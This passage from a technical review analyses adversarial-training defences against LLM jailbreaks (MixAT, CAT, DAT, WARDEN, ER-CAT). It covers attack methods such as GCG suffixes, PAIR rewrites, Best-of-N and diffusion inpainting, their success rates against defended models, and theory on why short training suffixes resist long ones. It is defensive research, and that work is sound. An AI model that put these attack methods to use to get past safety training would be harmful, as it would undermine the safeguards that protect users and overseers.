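MixAT trains for 300 steps and CAT for 760, so the team also trained CAT on the shorter schedule. Its ALO-ASR on Zephyr was 75%, which rules out shorter training as the cause of MixAT's improvement. A second control, which trained on the rewrites without perturbing them, had an ALO-ASR of 77.5%, mainly because GCG and human-written jailbreaks still worked.

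In another version, each batch contained either rewrites or perturbed plain requests, but never perturbed rewrites. MixAT had a lower ALO-ASR than this version at eight of the nine proportions of rewrites tested, so perturbing the rewrites worked better than alternating between the two attacks. Using rewrites in only a tenth of the batches was enough to reduce the ALO-ASR from 75% to 22.5%.

Adapting the attacks to the model during training also mattered. When all the attacks were generated in advance against the original Llama 3, the ALO-ASR was 55%, compared with 25% for normal MixAT. This is a cleaner test of adapting the attacks than anything from 2023, because both runs used the same kind of attack.

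MixAT took 8 GPU-hours on Zephyr and CAT took 13.3. MixAT finishes sooner only because it runs fewer steps, since each step takes 48 seconds compared with about 32 for CAT. Based on this CAT timing, R2D2 takes closer to ten times as much GPU time as CAT, not about 185 times as estimated earlier.

### Settings that change the result

Researchers usually test a defence in one configuration, and a company may run the model in another. Dékány and colleagues varied four settings.

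Turning on the chat template lowered R2D2's MMLU score from 56.1% to 47.8%, but MixAT's only from 56.2% to 55.9%. This supports the earlier finding that tests without the template had missed some of the damage R2D2 does to a model's usefulness. The team repeated only the usefulness tests with the template, because its attacks already used it.

The team trained and tested the models behind the main results with 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. Models trained and tested without quantisation were less robust, with the ALO-ASR on Zephyr rising from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT and from 67.5% to 90% for CAT. A developer who serves the model at full precision can therefore expect somewhat weaker protection than in the main results.

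Like CAT, MixAT trains LoRA adapters. A developer can adjust the trade-off between robustness and usefulness without retraining by multiplying the adapters by a constant. Larger values make the model more robust and less useful. Values between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness, and above 1 the model began to refuse too much.

The last setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The team sampled ten answers to each prompt from the MixAT version of Llama 3. At higher temperatures, the average ASR hardly changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful increased. An attacker can repeat a prompt, so a test with one answer per prompt underestimates the risk.

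### DAT: working backwards from the harmful answer

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that these methods focus on the wrong part of the problem. A model may resist an optimised suffix but comply when someone translates the request into a less common language or rephrases it in the past tense. These are ordinary ways of asking that the training data happened to leave out.

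In the min-max formula, this is the difference between the inner maximum and the average outside it. A stronger attack gets closer to the worst change to each training prompt, but it doesn't help with prompts missing from the training set. Hu and colleagues call the average loss over the training set the empirical risk, and the average loss over all natural prompts that lead to harmful answers the population risk. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), tries to narrow the gap between these risks by generating many more prompts.

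An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily produce a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so someone can supply the answer and have the model fill in the prompt. Researchers call this inpainting, after the technique for filling gaps in pictures.

Hu and colleagues used a diffusion model called LLaDA to build the training set as follows:

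1. They took 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, each with the opening of a harmful answer.
2. For each opening, LLaDA generated 1,000 prompts that could have led to it.
3. They ran the prompts on the model they wanted to protect and had StrongREJECT score its answers.
4. They kept the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, or 1,600 in all.

They then ran CAT on these prompts, but replaced its utility loss with a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers and removed the cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues had needed. They also removed the perturbation radius, so only the number of attack steps (20 or 40) limits how far the embeddings can move.

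The paper also proves a bound on how much can go wrong if the diffusion model is imperfect:

difference between the two risks ≤ 2 × M × d

The two risks are the average loss over real prompts and over prompts from the diffusion model. M is the largest absolute value the loss can have. The distance d measures how differently real people and the diffusion model phrase prompts for the same answer, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If M is 5 and d is 0.1, the risks differ by at most 1.

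The proof is sound but is of little use for judging the trained models. Two numbers between −M and M differ by at most 2M, so the bound is useful only when d is well below 1. Hu and colleagues don't measure d, which is probably large for whole sentences. The bound also assumes a limited loss, but their training drops the cut-offs that limit it. It assumes that the program uses everything the diffusion model generates, but they keep only the best 16 of every 1,000 prompts. The bound also applies to an average over natural prompts, but an attacker looks for the worst one.

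### What DAT achieved

The team tested its models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Two of the attacks are new here. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request, with random changes to spelling, word order and capital letters. The inpainting attack uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. Each counts as successful if any one attempt works. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. "Any attack" is the equivalent of ALO-ASR and also includes asking the plain question 1,000 times.

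| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

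Inpainting broke every earlier defence on most requests, and DAT cut its success rate by more than half. On Qwen2.5 14B the contrast was stronger, with an any-attack rate of 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT with GCG. The usefulness scores on Llama 3 are close to CAT's. On Qwen, DAT answered 46.4% of XSTest requests, compared with 74.8% for the original model, and lost 4.6 points on the easier ARC test. (The untrained Llama 3 scores 66% on XSTest here and 98% in Dékány and colleagues' tests, so these scores are comparable only within one paper.)

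The fifth row shows why DAT needs both of its parts. Training on the new prompts without the embedding attack protects well against inpainting but leaves the model open to Best-of-N and, to a lesser extent, GCG. CAT, which uses the embedding attack alone, protects against those two but leaves the model open to inpainting. DAT protects no better than CAT against suffix attacks.

The main comparison favours DAT, because the hardest attack in the test generates its prompts by the same method as DAT's training data. R2D2 had the same advantage against GCG. The requests in the test come from a different collection, so DAT can't have succeeded by memorising prompts, but only DAT trained on this style of attack. Hu and colleagues also begin with attacks that change a request's tense or language, which DAT should help against if their argument is right, but they test neither.

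Raising the number of prompts for each behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the inpainting rate from 54% to 22%. These models answered about 40% of XSTest requests, slightly fewer than the DAT model in the table, which may explain the DAT model's higher rate of 32%. The quality of the prompts mattered even more than their number. Training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour gave a rate of 61%, worse than training on a single effective one.

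Hu and colleagues take this last result as evidence that training prompts must come from the natural range of harmful requests. But all of the prompts came from the same diffusion model, and the team sorted them by whether they worked on the target. The comparison therefore shows that a model learns more from attacks that succeed, which Ge and colleagues' 2023 training largely lacked, but not that the attacks have to be natural. Hu and colleagues also attribute MixAT's failure to its reliance on attacks specific to one model, such as GCG. That explanation is weak too, because only a tenth of the training examples in that version were GCG suffixes, and nearly half were fluent rewrites.

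### Giving difficult examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over the training examples, so a few attacks that still work can have little effect on the average when many others fail. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which keeps the same attacks but changes how the losses are averaged. It weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a positive number that the program adjusts during training. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, a τ of 10 gives them 45% and 55% of the weight, and a τ of 1 gives them 12% and 88%. The method is information-theoretic because it trains for the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance of equal weights, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. WARDEN helped CAPO most, lowering the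 average ASR from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr and from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral. The gains for CAT and MixAT were smaller, and one CAT version of Llama 3 reached an ASR of zero but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. The average ASR covers plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. It leaves out PAIR, TAP and PAP, the attacks CAT had handled worst, so WARDEN's effect on that weakness is unknown.

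### Attacks outside the test

The version of MixAT with GCG suffixes had an ALO-ASR of 15% on Llama 3 in its developers' tests and 77% in Hu and colleagues'. ALO-ASR is a worst-case measure, so it depends on which attacks are tested. The two tests used different requests and judges, but the main reason for the gap is a new attack, inpainting. No other attack in the second test succeeded more than 4% of the time.

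Rando, Zhang and colleagues stated the objection in general terms in a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. In the standard image tests, the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, so researchers can state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand. But a chatbot's user can send any text, and nobody knows how to define the set of all possible jailbreaks. This leaves the set S in the min-max formula undefined, and no test can measure how close a defence comes to the worst case.

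This objection seems right for jailbreaks in general. Dékány and colleagues say that adversarial training remains vulnerable to people who invent new strategies. Suffix attacks are a partial exception, because the suffixes of a given length form a well-defined set. But nobody can search the whole set, so GCG's success rate is only a lower limit on how often some suffix would work. Even so, testing two models against the same attacks with the same amount of computation can show which one resists those attacks better.

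In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks tailored to each target had defeated a range of published defences. They did not test R2D2 or CAT, but Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion had already defeated R2D2 with an adapted attack.

The newer methods have not had a comparable test. GCG and PAIR search against the defended model, but the researchers ran them with standard settings and didn't redesign them around the defence. The inpainting prompts were not adapted to the defended model at all, and they still broke CAT on 88 of 100 requests. An attacker who kept improving the prompts that came closest to working against DAT would probably succeed more than 32% of the time.

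## 2025 to 2026: theory of why limited training attacks protect against stronger ones

Attackers who adapt to these defences can often get past them, but the defences also work in some cases where there is no obvious reason to expect it. Models trained on short suffixes also resist long ones, even though a long suffix gives an attacker far more strings to choose from. Training on CAT's shifted embeddings, which correspond to no real text, protects against suffixes made of real tokens. A group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia has published a mathematical explanation of each result. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain the one on suffix length in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, and Fu and Wang explain the one on embeddings.

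### A transformer that does regression

Nobody can calculate in advance the weights that training will give a chatbot, so both papers analyse a far simpler model. Its prompts use numbers instead of words, giving examples of a hidden rule and then a new input whose output the model has to predict. For example, after 1 → 3 and −1 → −3, it should answer 6 for the input 2. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning.

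In the papers, each input x is a vector of d numbers, and the rule multiplies it by a hidden vector to give the output y. The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different tokens. After training, its answer comes down to

answer = (average of yᵢ × xᵢ over the examples) × A × new input

where A stands for the weights it has learned. In the example above the average is 3, so with A = 1 the answer is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6.

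The attacker appends M more examples of the same rule and moves each new input by a distance of at most ε, leaving the outputs unchanged. Suppose the attacker adds 1 → 3 and moves the 1 to −2. The new product is −6, so the average over the three examples drops from 3 to 0 and the answer drops from 6 to 0. The limit on the distance is necessary because an attacker without one can produce any answer by changing a single example, as Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*.

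The parts of this model correspond to parts of a chatbot as follows.

| Regression model | Chatbot |
|---|---|
| Input xᵢ | A token in the prompt |
| Output yᵢ | The token that comes next |
| M added examples with shifted inputs | An attack suffix of M tokens |
| Limit ε on each shift | The limited vocabulary the attacker can use |
| Error in the answer | Success of the attack |

Fu and colleagues justify the limit on each shift by representing each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Swapping one token for another then always moves the list by a distance of √2.

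### Where the square root comes from

The regression model can resist an attack only by lowering A, which gives the examples less weight. This reduces the damage from the attack but also pulls correct answers towards zero, so training has to balance these two effects.

The training loss is the squared error, so a suffix's contribution to it grows with the square of the suffix length, as long as the suffix is short compared with the rest of the prompt. The best compromise then makes A roughly proportional to 1/M_train², where M_train is the length of the training suffix. An attack of length M_test on the trained model shifts its answer in proportion to M_test × A, or roughly M_test/M_train². To keep this shift constant as attacks get longer, the defender only has to increase M_train in proportion to the square root of M_test.

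The bound that Fu and colleagues prove is

error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test²/M_train⁴)

Here N is the number of examples before the suffix, and O(…) means "at most some constant times". The last term is the same for a training suffix of length 5 against an attack of length 25 as for 10 against 100, because in both cases the training length is the square root of the attack length. The paper states that training on suffixes of length on the order of √M is enough against attacks of length on the order of M. The theorem doesn't supply the constants, so it doesn't determine whether 10 is a better training length than 2 or 50 against an attack of length 100.

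The unsimplified bound has no hidden constants, so one can calculate its value. The next table does this for inputs with 20 entries of unit variance, 100 original examples, ε² = 20 and an attack of length 100. The middle column shows how large the trained model's answers are on average without an attack, as a share of the correct value. The last column divides the bound by the error of a model that always answers zero.

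| Training suffix | Average answer, no attack | Bound, relative to always answering zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 280 |
| 5 | 47% | 95 |
| 10 | 22% | 24 |
| 20 | 8% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 2% | 4.2 |

Training with a suffix a tenth as long as the attack suffix already lowers the bound by more than 90%, but it does so by making the model nearly ignore its prompt, and the average answer falls to about a fifth of what it should be. The bound also never falls below four times the error of a model that always answers zero, whose output no suffix can affect. The bound therefore cannot distinguish a robust and useful model from one that ignores its examples. Part of the shrinkage in the answers is an artefact, because the proof replaces the real training loss with a larger one that is easier to solve, which exaggerates the attack.

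### Suffix lengths on real models

Fu and colleagues tested the rule on five chatbots with 7 or 8 billion weights: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained versions of each on GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, then attacked every version with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. They ran a new 150-step search for each of 1,000 training attacks instead of keeping a pool as R2D2 does. They tested only 64 token swaps per step, for a total of 9.6 million, which is close to the 10.2 million in R2D2's published run. Their loss has a toward term and a utility term but no away term.

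For each chatbot, they compared GCG's success rate with the ratio √M_test/M_train over all 48 combinations of lengths. The correlation was strong, above 0.7 on all five. It also held when they trained Vicuna and Qwen with BEAST, an attack that builds a suffix one token at a time. But the results were mixed when they trained with GCG and tested with other attacks. On Llama 3, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, a suffix search that needs only query access to its target. Two other suffix attacks rarely succeeded after the training, so their success rates varied too little to show much correlation.

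The paper gives exact rates for a larger model, Vicuna 13B. The table shows GCG's success rate on 100 requests, where an attack counts as successful if any of ten answers is harmful.

| Attack suffix (tokens) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Trained on 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
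| Trained on 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

Training on 20 tokens evidently protects against suffixes six times as long. The table also gives some evidence against the simplest alternative to the square-root rule, which is that only the ratio of attack length to training length matters. An attack four times as long as the training suffix succeeded 30% of the time against the first trained model and 6% against the second. Under the square-root rule, a 5-token attack on the first model should do about as well as an 80-token attack on the second, and their success rates of 11% and 6% are close enough that the difference could be chance. A cube root would also fit these numbers, since the model trained on 20 tokens shows no sign of weakening at any length tested.

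The failure rates also suggest that the missing constants matter. With a constant of 1, the square-root rule would match training on 5 tokens to 25-token suffixes, but the model trained on 5 tokens failed 30% of the time at 20 tokens and 53% at 40. If the same pattern holds for longer suffixes, training on 10 tokens would be a poor defence against 100-token ones.

Other results go against the theory. In the regression model, longer attacks always do more damage, but for Llama 3 trained on 30-token suffixes, GCG's success rate fell from 11% with 5 tokens to 1% with 120. GCG may have had too few steps to search the longer suffixes well. It swaps one token per step and had 500 steps at every length, which is 100 swaps per position in a 5-token suffix and about four in a 120-token one. That was plenty against the undefended Vicuna but may be too little against a trained model. The models may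 also have learned to recognise gibberish, as R2D2 seems to have done, and more gibberish may be easier to recognise. In that case, short training suffixes would protect against long ones for a reason unrelated to the theorem.

The practical gain is modest. Training Vicuna 7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones, so the shorter suffixes cut training time by about a third. GCG's default was already 20 tokens, and these results are a good reason not to use longer suffixes.

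Fu and colleagues report that the adversarially trained models won about half or more of their AlpacaEval comparisons with an older OpenAI model, after correcting for answer length, and call this comparable usefulness. In Fu and Wang's later tests with the same opponent and judge, chatbots of this size without adversarial training mostly won between 77% and 91%, so a score near 50% would be a considerable loss.

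### Why shifted embeddings can help

Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix W to the regression model to convert each input into an embedding before the attention layer, as a language model does with tokens. During training, the attacker shifts each example's embedding by up to ε. At test time, the attacker shifts each of the last M raw inputs by up to ρ. This represents a suffix attack with real tokens.

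The case where inputs and embeddings are single numbers shows the mechanism. If W multiplies each input by σ and the prompt has many examples, the weight that the trained model gives to its examples is

σ²/(σ² + ε²)

With σ = 1, this equals 1 when ε = 0, 0.5 when ε = 1 and 0.2 when ε = 2. Training on shifted embeddings makes the model rely less on its examples, which reduces the damage from any change to them, even one unlike the changes in training. In the regression model, this explains why training on shifted embeddings also protects against attacks that use real tokens.

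For vectors, the result depends on the singular values of W. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the stretching factors along its main directions. A large one magnifies the attacker's shifts in that direction, while one near zero almost erases the differences between inputs. The bound is

error ≤ O((1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1)

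where σ_min is the smallest singular value. The bound falls as ε grows, and rises with the length and strength of the test attack. Suppose W has three singular values, 1, 2 and 3. The fraction is then 98 for ε = 0, 49 for ε = 1 and about 5.8 for ε = 2. If all three were 2, which leaves their average unchanged, it would be 3 even with ε = 0. According to the bound, a robust model therefore needs an embedding matrix whose singular values are neither very large nor very small.

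The argument for a larger ε has a gap because the bound treats W as given, but training can change it. If training multiplied every embedding by 10 and divided the attention weights by 100 to compensate, the model's normal answers would stay the same, but a shift of size ε would have only a tenth of the effect. In the formula for single numbers, the weight on the examples goes back towards 1 as σ grows, and the protection against changes to the raw inputs disappears. Larger embeddings always lower the training loss in the theory, so training favours this change. Fu and Wang miss the problem because their proof treats a term that contains W as a constant. The bound still holds for each fixed W, but it doesn't follow that training with a larger radius makes the model more robust.

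In practice, a model may not be able to weaken the attack by enlarging its embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues measure ε relative to the average embedding length, so the permitted shift would grow with the embeddings if the program kept updating that average. Short fine-tuning also leaves little time for embeddings to grow.

### ER-CAT

Fu and Wang used the result about singular values to change CAT. Their method, embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training (ER-CAT), minimises

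CAT's loss + β × the sum of (σᵢ − average σ)²

The sum is the variance of the singular values multiplied by their number, and β sets its weight. Minimising the sum pushes the large singular values down and the small ones up. Both happened in the experiments, though the change may have been too small, according to the paper. The penalty doesn't stop all the singular values from growing together, but their average changed by less than 2% on every model.

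They trained six chatbots with ε = 0.05 and attacked them with six methods. Four were GCG, BEAST, GCQ and PAIR. The other two were DeepInception, which uses a fixed role-play prompt, and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, a gradient search that produces readable suffixes (a different attack from the AutoDAN in HarmBench). All suffixes had 20 tokens. Each cell gives the average attack success rate over five answers, first for CAT and then for ER-CAT.

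| Model | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | Zhu's AutoDAN | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6 / 16.4% | 14.4 / 16.2% | 4.6 / 6.4% | 0.4 / 2.2% | 5.8 / 8.2% | 7.8 / 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 / 7.6% | 5.0 / 6.6% | 3.2 / 3.2% | 0.8 / 0.4% | 1.0 / 0.8% | 12.2 / 16.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6 / 15.6% | 17.2 / 10.4% | 8.0 / 1.2% | 4.0 / 0.4% | 8.0 / 2.0% | 13.4 / 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 / 2.4% | 4.4 / 9.0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 5.0 / 3.8% |
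| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 / 16.8% | 21.2 / 15.4% | 17.8 / 6.6% | 0 / 0% | 0.2 / 1.4% | 15.2 / 13.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0 / 16.0% | 11.2 / 10.4% | 2.6 / 6.2% | 0.2 / 1.6% | 0.2 / 0% | 4.4 / 3.6% |

The usefulness scores are win rates on the same version of AlpacaEval as before.

| Model | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
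| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT has a lower attack success rate in 18 of the 36 comparisons and a higher one in 13. Fu and Wang conclude that it gives a better balance of robustness and usefulness. Their conclusion holds for Llama 2, where ER-CAT is more robust against every attack and loses less than two points of usefulness, and probably for Qwen. On Vicuna, it keeps far more of the usefulness, but PAIR succeeds twice as often. On Llama 3.1, usefulness drops by a further 16 points with hardly any gain in robustness, a result that the paper's discussion of the results omits.

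It is also unclear whether the penalty on the singular values is responsible for ER-CAT's results. CAT's loss in these experiments multiplies the safety terms by 0.5, while ER-CAT's multiplies them by 0.1. Giving less weight to safety should by itself produce a more useful and less robust model, which is what happened on Vicuna and Mistral. The experiments lack a control that trains CAT with a weight of 0.1. The paper does vary β between 0.2 and 1 on two models, but the results show little relation to it. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate is 13.8% at the lowest β and 16.2% at the highest, but reaches 30% in between. The paper suggests that the optimiser, AdamW, may cancel β's effect by rescaling the gradients. But AdamW rescales the whole gradient of each parameter, so it could cancel β's effect only where the penalty dominates the other loss terms.

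In the second table, Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8% after CAT, whereas in the original experiments its MT-Bench score fell by less than one point out of 10. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different training settings and tests. But Fu and Wang had already relaxed CAT's cut-offs to preserve usefulness, and with the original cut-offs the win rate was even lower, at 12.1%.

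ER-CAT adds 9% to 36% to CAT's training time, or about two or three minutes per run.

### How much carries over to chatbots

Linear attention is probably the least serious simplification. Anwar and colleagues found that both linear transformers and transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, are vulnerable to attacks on the examples in their prompts, and that adversarial training makes them much more robust. However, their GPT-2 models were still doing regression.

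Replacing refusal with regression matters more. The square root in the theorem comes from squaring a numerical error, which a refusal doesn't have. The attacker in the theory only needs to make the answer wrong, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer. The regression model becomes robust by giving its whole prompt less weight, while a chatbot could in principle learn to ignore the suffix and still read the request. The over-refusal and weaker conversation seen after adversarial training are only loosely analogous to the shrinking answers in the theory.

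Both results are also upper bounds on the error, so a smaller bound for one model than for another doesn't prove that the first model is more robust. The experiments confirm the general prediction that training on short suffixes protects against long ones, at least for GCG and BEAST. They are consistent with the square-root relationship but don't establish it.

The prediction that a larger embedding radius gives more robustness has weaker support. Xhonneux and colleagues' Gemma results are contradictory on this point. Fu and Wang varied ε between 0 and 0.1 on Vicuna and Qwen. On Vicuna, the clearest effect of a larger radius was that the CAT-trained model's usefulness fell quickly. The formula also contains ε⁴, which is about 0.000006 at the radius they normally use. Taken literally, the formula would predict almost no benefit from such small shifts unless the smallest singular value were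 about as small.

Neither theory covers attacks that rewrite the request, which MixAT tries to address by training on rewrites. Fu and colleagues tested one such attack, PAIR, and found that the length of the training suffixes made no clear difference to its success rate. On Vicuna 7B, the rate was 84% before training, 53% after training on 5 tokens and 55% after training on 50. On Qwen, it fell from 71% to 20% with 5 tokens and 26% with 50. The regression model does not explain why training on suffixes, whatever their length, gave some protection against PAIR.

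## What access to a model each training step needs

Researchers developed R2D2, CAT and their successors on their own machines, with full access to the model's weights. Companies that build products on someone else's model usually have much less access. Which of them could use these defences depends on which of a method's operations are necessary and which it uses only because they were available.

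### Operations in the inner step

GCG, the attack used in R2D2, needs the gradient of the loss with respect to each token in the suffix. It represents each position as a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, and the gradient estimates how the loss would change if a different token were in that position. A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 give 640,000 estimates.

GCG also needs the probability that the model's answer begins with a chosen phrase, called the target opening, after each candidate suffix. The answers themselves are a poor substitute for these probabilities. If one suffix gives the phrase a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.01, the model will almost always refuse after either one, so the refusals don't show that the second suffix is the better starting point. Measuring these probabilities takes most of the computation. Xhonneux and colleagues count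 2,565 forward passes and only 5 backward passes in the five GCG steps that R2D2 runs on a test case.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) requires feeding the model embedding vectors that don't correspond to any token, then getting the gradient with respect to those vectors. An ordinary chat service doesn't allow this because it accepts text and looks up the embeddings itself.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also has to write its shifts into the model's hidden layers. Sheshadri and colleagues shifted only the vectors at the prompt's positions, not the answer's. Writing to one layer is enough to run the method, but they usually got better results from shifting several.

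None of these operations requires a copy of the weights. A developer could keep the weights on its own servers, accept altered vectors from an outsider and send back gradients, but the commercial services described below don't offer this.

### Attacks found by queries alone

The inner step can work without gradients. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, needs only the target model's answers. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about $0.03 to find a successful jailbreak for a JailbreakBench request. GCG needed specialised hardware and usually took much longer.

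R2D2's published run made 4,000 attacks on prompts and took 128 GPU-hours. At Robey's rates, PAIR would need about 38 hours and $120 for that many attacks. This estimate is optimistic, because PAIR would need more attempts as the model became harder to break, and might stop succeeding. Ge and colleagues ran short of useful attacks for this reason after four rounds. Still, an inner step that uses only queries is affordable.

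Adversarial training that finds its attacks without gradients probably gives weaker protection. The best evidence comes from the DAT experiments, in which Hu and colleagues chose training prompts using only the model's answers. Training on those prompts alone left Llama 3 8B much more open to GCG and Best-of-N than training that added CAT's embedding attack. The collected prompts stayed fixed during training, which may explain some of the gap.

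A defender could also search for suffixes by querying the model. GCQ does this, but in Fu and Wang's tests it succeeded less often than GCG against all six models trained with CAT. GCQ's suffixes would therefore probably be weaker attacks to train on.

Developers could also run the full search on an open-weight model and train the target on the resulting attacks, but this works only if the two models share weaknesses. In He and colleagues' experiments, the full model learned little from attacks on a heavily reduced copy of itself, and an unrelated open model would differ even more. Suffixes made of real tokens may transfer better than the shifted vectors used in those experiments, since such suffixes transferred to several commercial models in 2023. But suffixes transferred from Llama 2 and Vicuna never succeeded against R2D2, and a model learns little from attacks it already resists.

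### The outer step

The outer step has no such substitute, because a jailbreak prompt found in the inner step will keep working until something in the model changes.

CAT requires more than the ability to send text to the model, even though it leaves the original weights fixed. It trains LoRA adapters, which are small matrices of weights added to the model, and someone has to load them wherever the model runs.

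Some defences, such as filters, leave the model unchanged. Of these, *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) comes closest to adversarial training, because it optimises defensive text to accompany each request, where R2D2 would adjust the weights. The researchers could therefore use it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, anyone who reaches the model without the defensive text will find it as vulnerable as before.

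### Four positions

The table shows which of these operations are available to a model's developer, someone who has downloaded open weights, a customer who uses a fine-tuning service, and a customer who can only send queries.

| Position | Read answers | Measure the probability of a chosen phrase | Compute gradients | Shift embeddings | Write to hidden layers | Change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
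| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Downloader of open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in their own copy |
| Fine-tuning customer | Yes | At most for tokens the model writes | No | No | No | Only through submitted data |
| Query customer | Yes | At most for tokens the model writes | No | No | No | No |

R2D2, CAT and LAT each require the access in the last column and at least one of the four kinds in the columns before it. Developers in the first two positions have every kind of access listed. The fine-tuning customer has a limited form of one of the two requirements, and someone in the last position has neither.

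### The claim that closed models are out of reach

Researchers often write that defences of this kind cannot be used on closed commercial models. In *SMOOTHLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) argue that because these models are opaque, candidate defences must "rely solely on query access". *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* leaves two rival defences out of its tests on OpenAI's models on the grounds that they work only on open-source models.

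This is true of customers with query access, including most academics who study these models, but not of the developer. OpenAI has GPT-4's weights and can run any of the operations in the table. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops the closed Gemini models, call adversarial training the basic defence against jailbreaks, but that does not show how much developers use it in practice.

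Robey and colleagues also say that retraining is computationally infeasible for language models. That was a common view when they first submitted the paper in October 2023, but they kept the sentence in the June 2024 revision, after R2D2 and CAT had appeared. A narrower doubt about scale is reasonable, because Xhonneux and colleagues did not have the compute to try CAT on models with 70 billion weights or more, and the largest model Dékány and colleagues trained with MixAT had 32 billion. A company that can afford to train a much larger model from scratch can presumably afford to fine-tune it, but the experiments on smaller models don't show how well the defence would work on it.

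For the fine-tuning customer, the claim is partly true.

### Training on submitted examples

In the usual arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, each with a prompt and the desired answer. The customer also chooses a base model, a training method and a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. OpenAI then updates the weights on its own machines and gives the customer the name of a tuned model to query, but doesn't show the customer the weights or gradients.

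Such a job has no inner step. The attack prompts in the file are chosen before the job starts and stay the same while the model changes. The customer can look for new attacks only after the job has finished and the tuned model accepts queries. They can then put the new attacks in a second file and continue training from the tuned model. OpenAI allows this, and so does Google, as Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* explains.

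Refreshing the attacks as often as R2D2 or CAT does would be impractical. An example job in OpenAI's guide took about 15 minutes with only 1,700 training tokens. CAT makes 780 weight updates, with new attacks for each one. If every update were a separate job of that length, the run would take more than eight days. Xhonneux and colleagues timed it at about 42 minutes on a single A100. The customer still couldn't submit shifted embeddings, because the file can contain only ordinary data such as text.

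Refreshing the test cases a few times during training is realistic and may be enough to help. Mazeika and colleagues point out that Ge and colleagues generated new test cases only four times in their MART experiment. MART needs gradients from the target model only for fine-tuning. Its attacker and scoring models are separate from the target, so a customer could run them and leave the weight updates to the provider. In the original experiment, human raters found that the share of unsafe answers fell by about half. That result applies to readable prompts and doesn't show that the model would withstand a new suffix search.

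The customer also has little control over the loss. Supervised tuning raises the probability of the submitted answers. If the customer submits refusals for the attacks and normal answers for harmless requests, supervised tuning can imitate CAT's toward and utility terms, but not its away term. Preference tuning takes a better and a worse answer to each prompt, so it resembles CAPO without the embedding attack.

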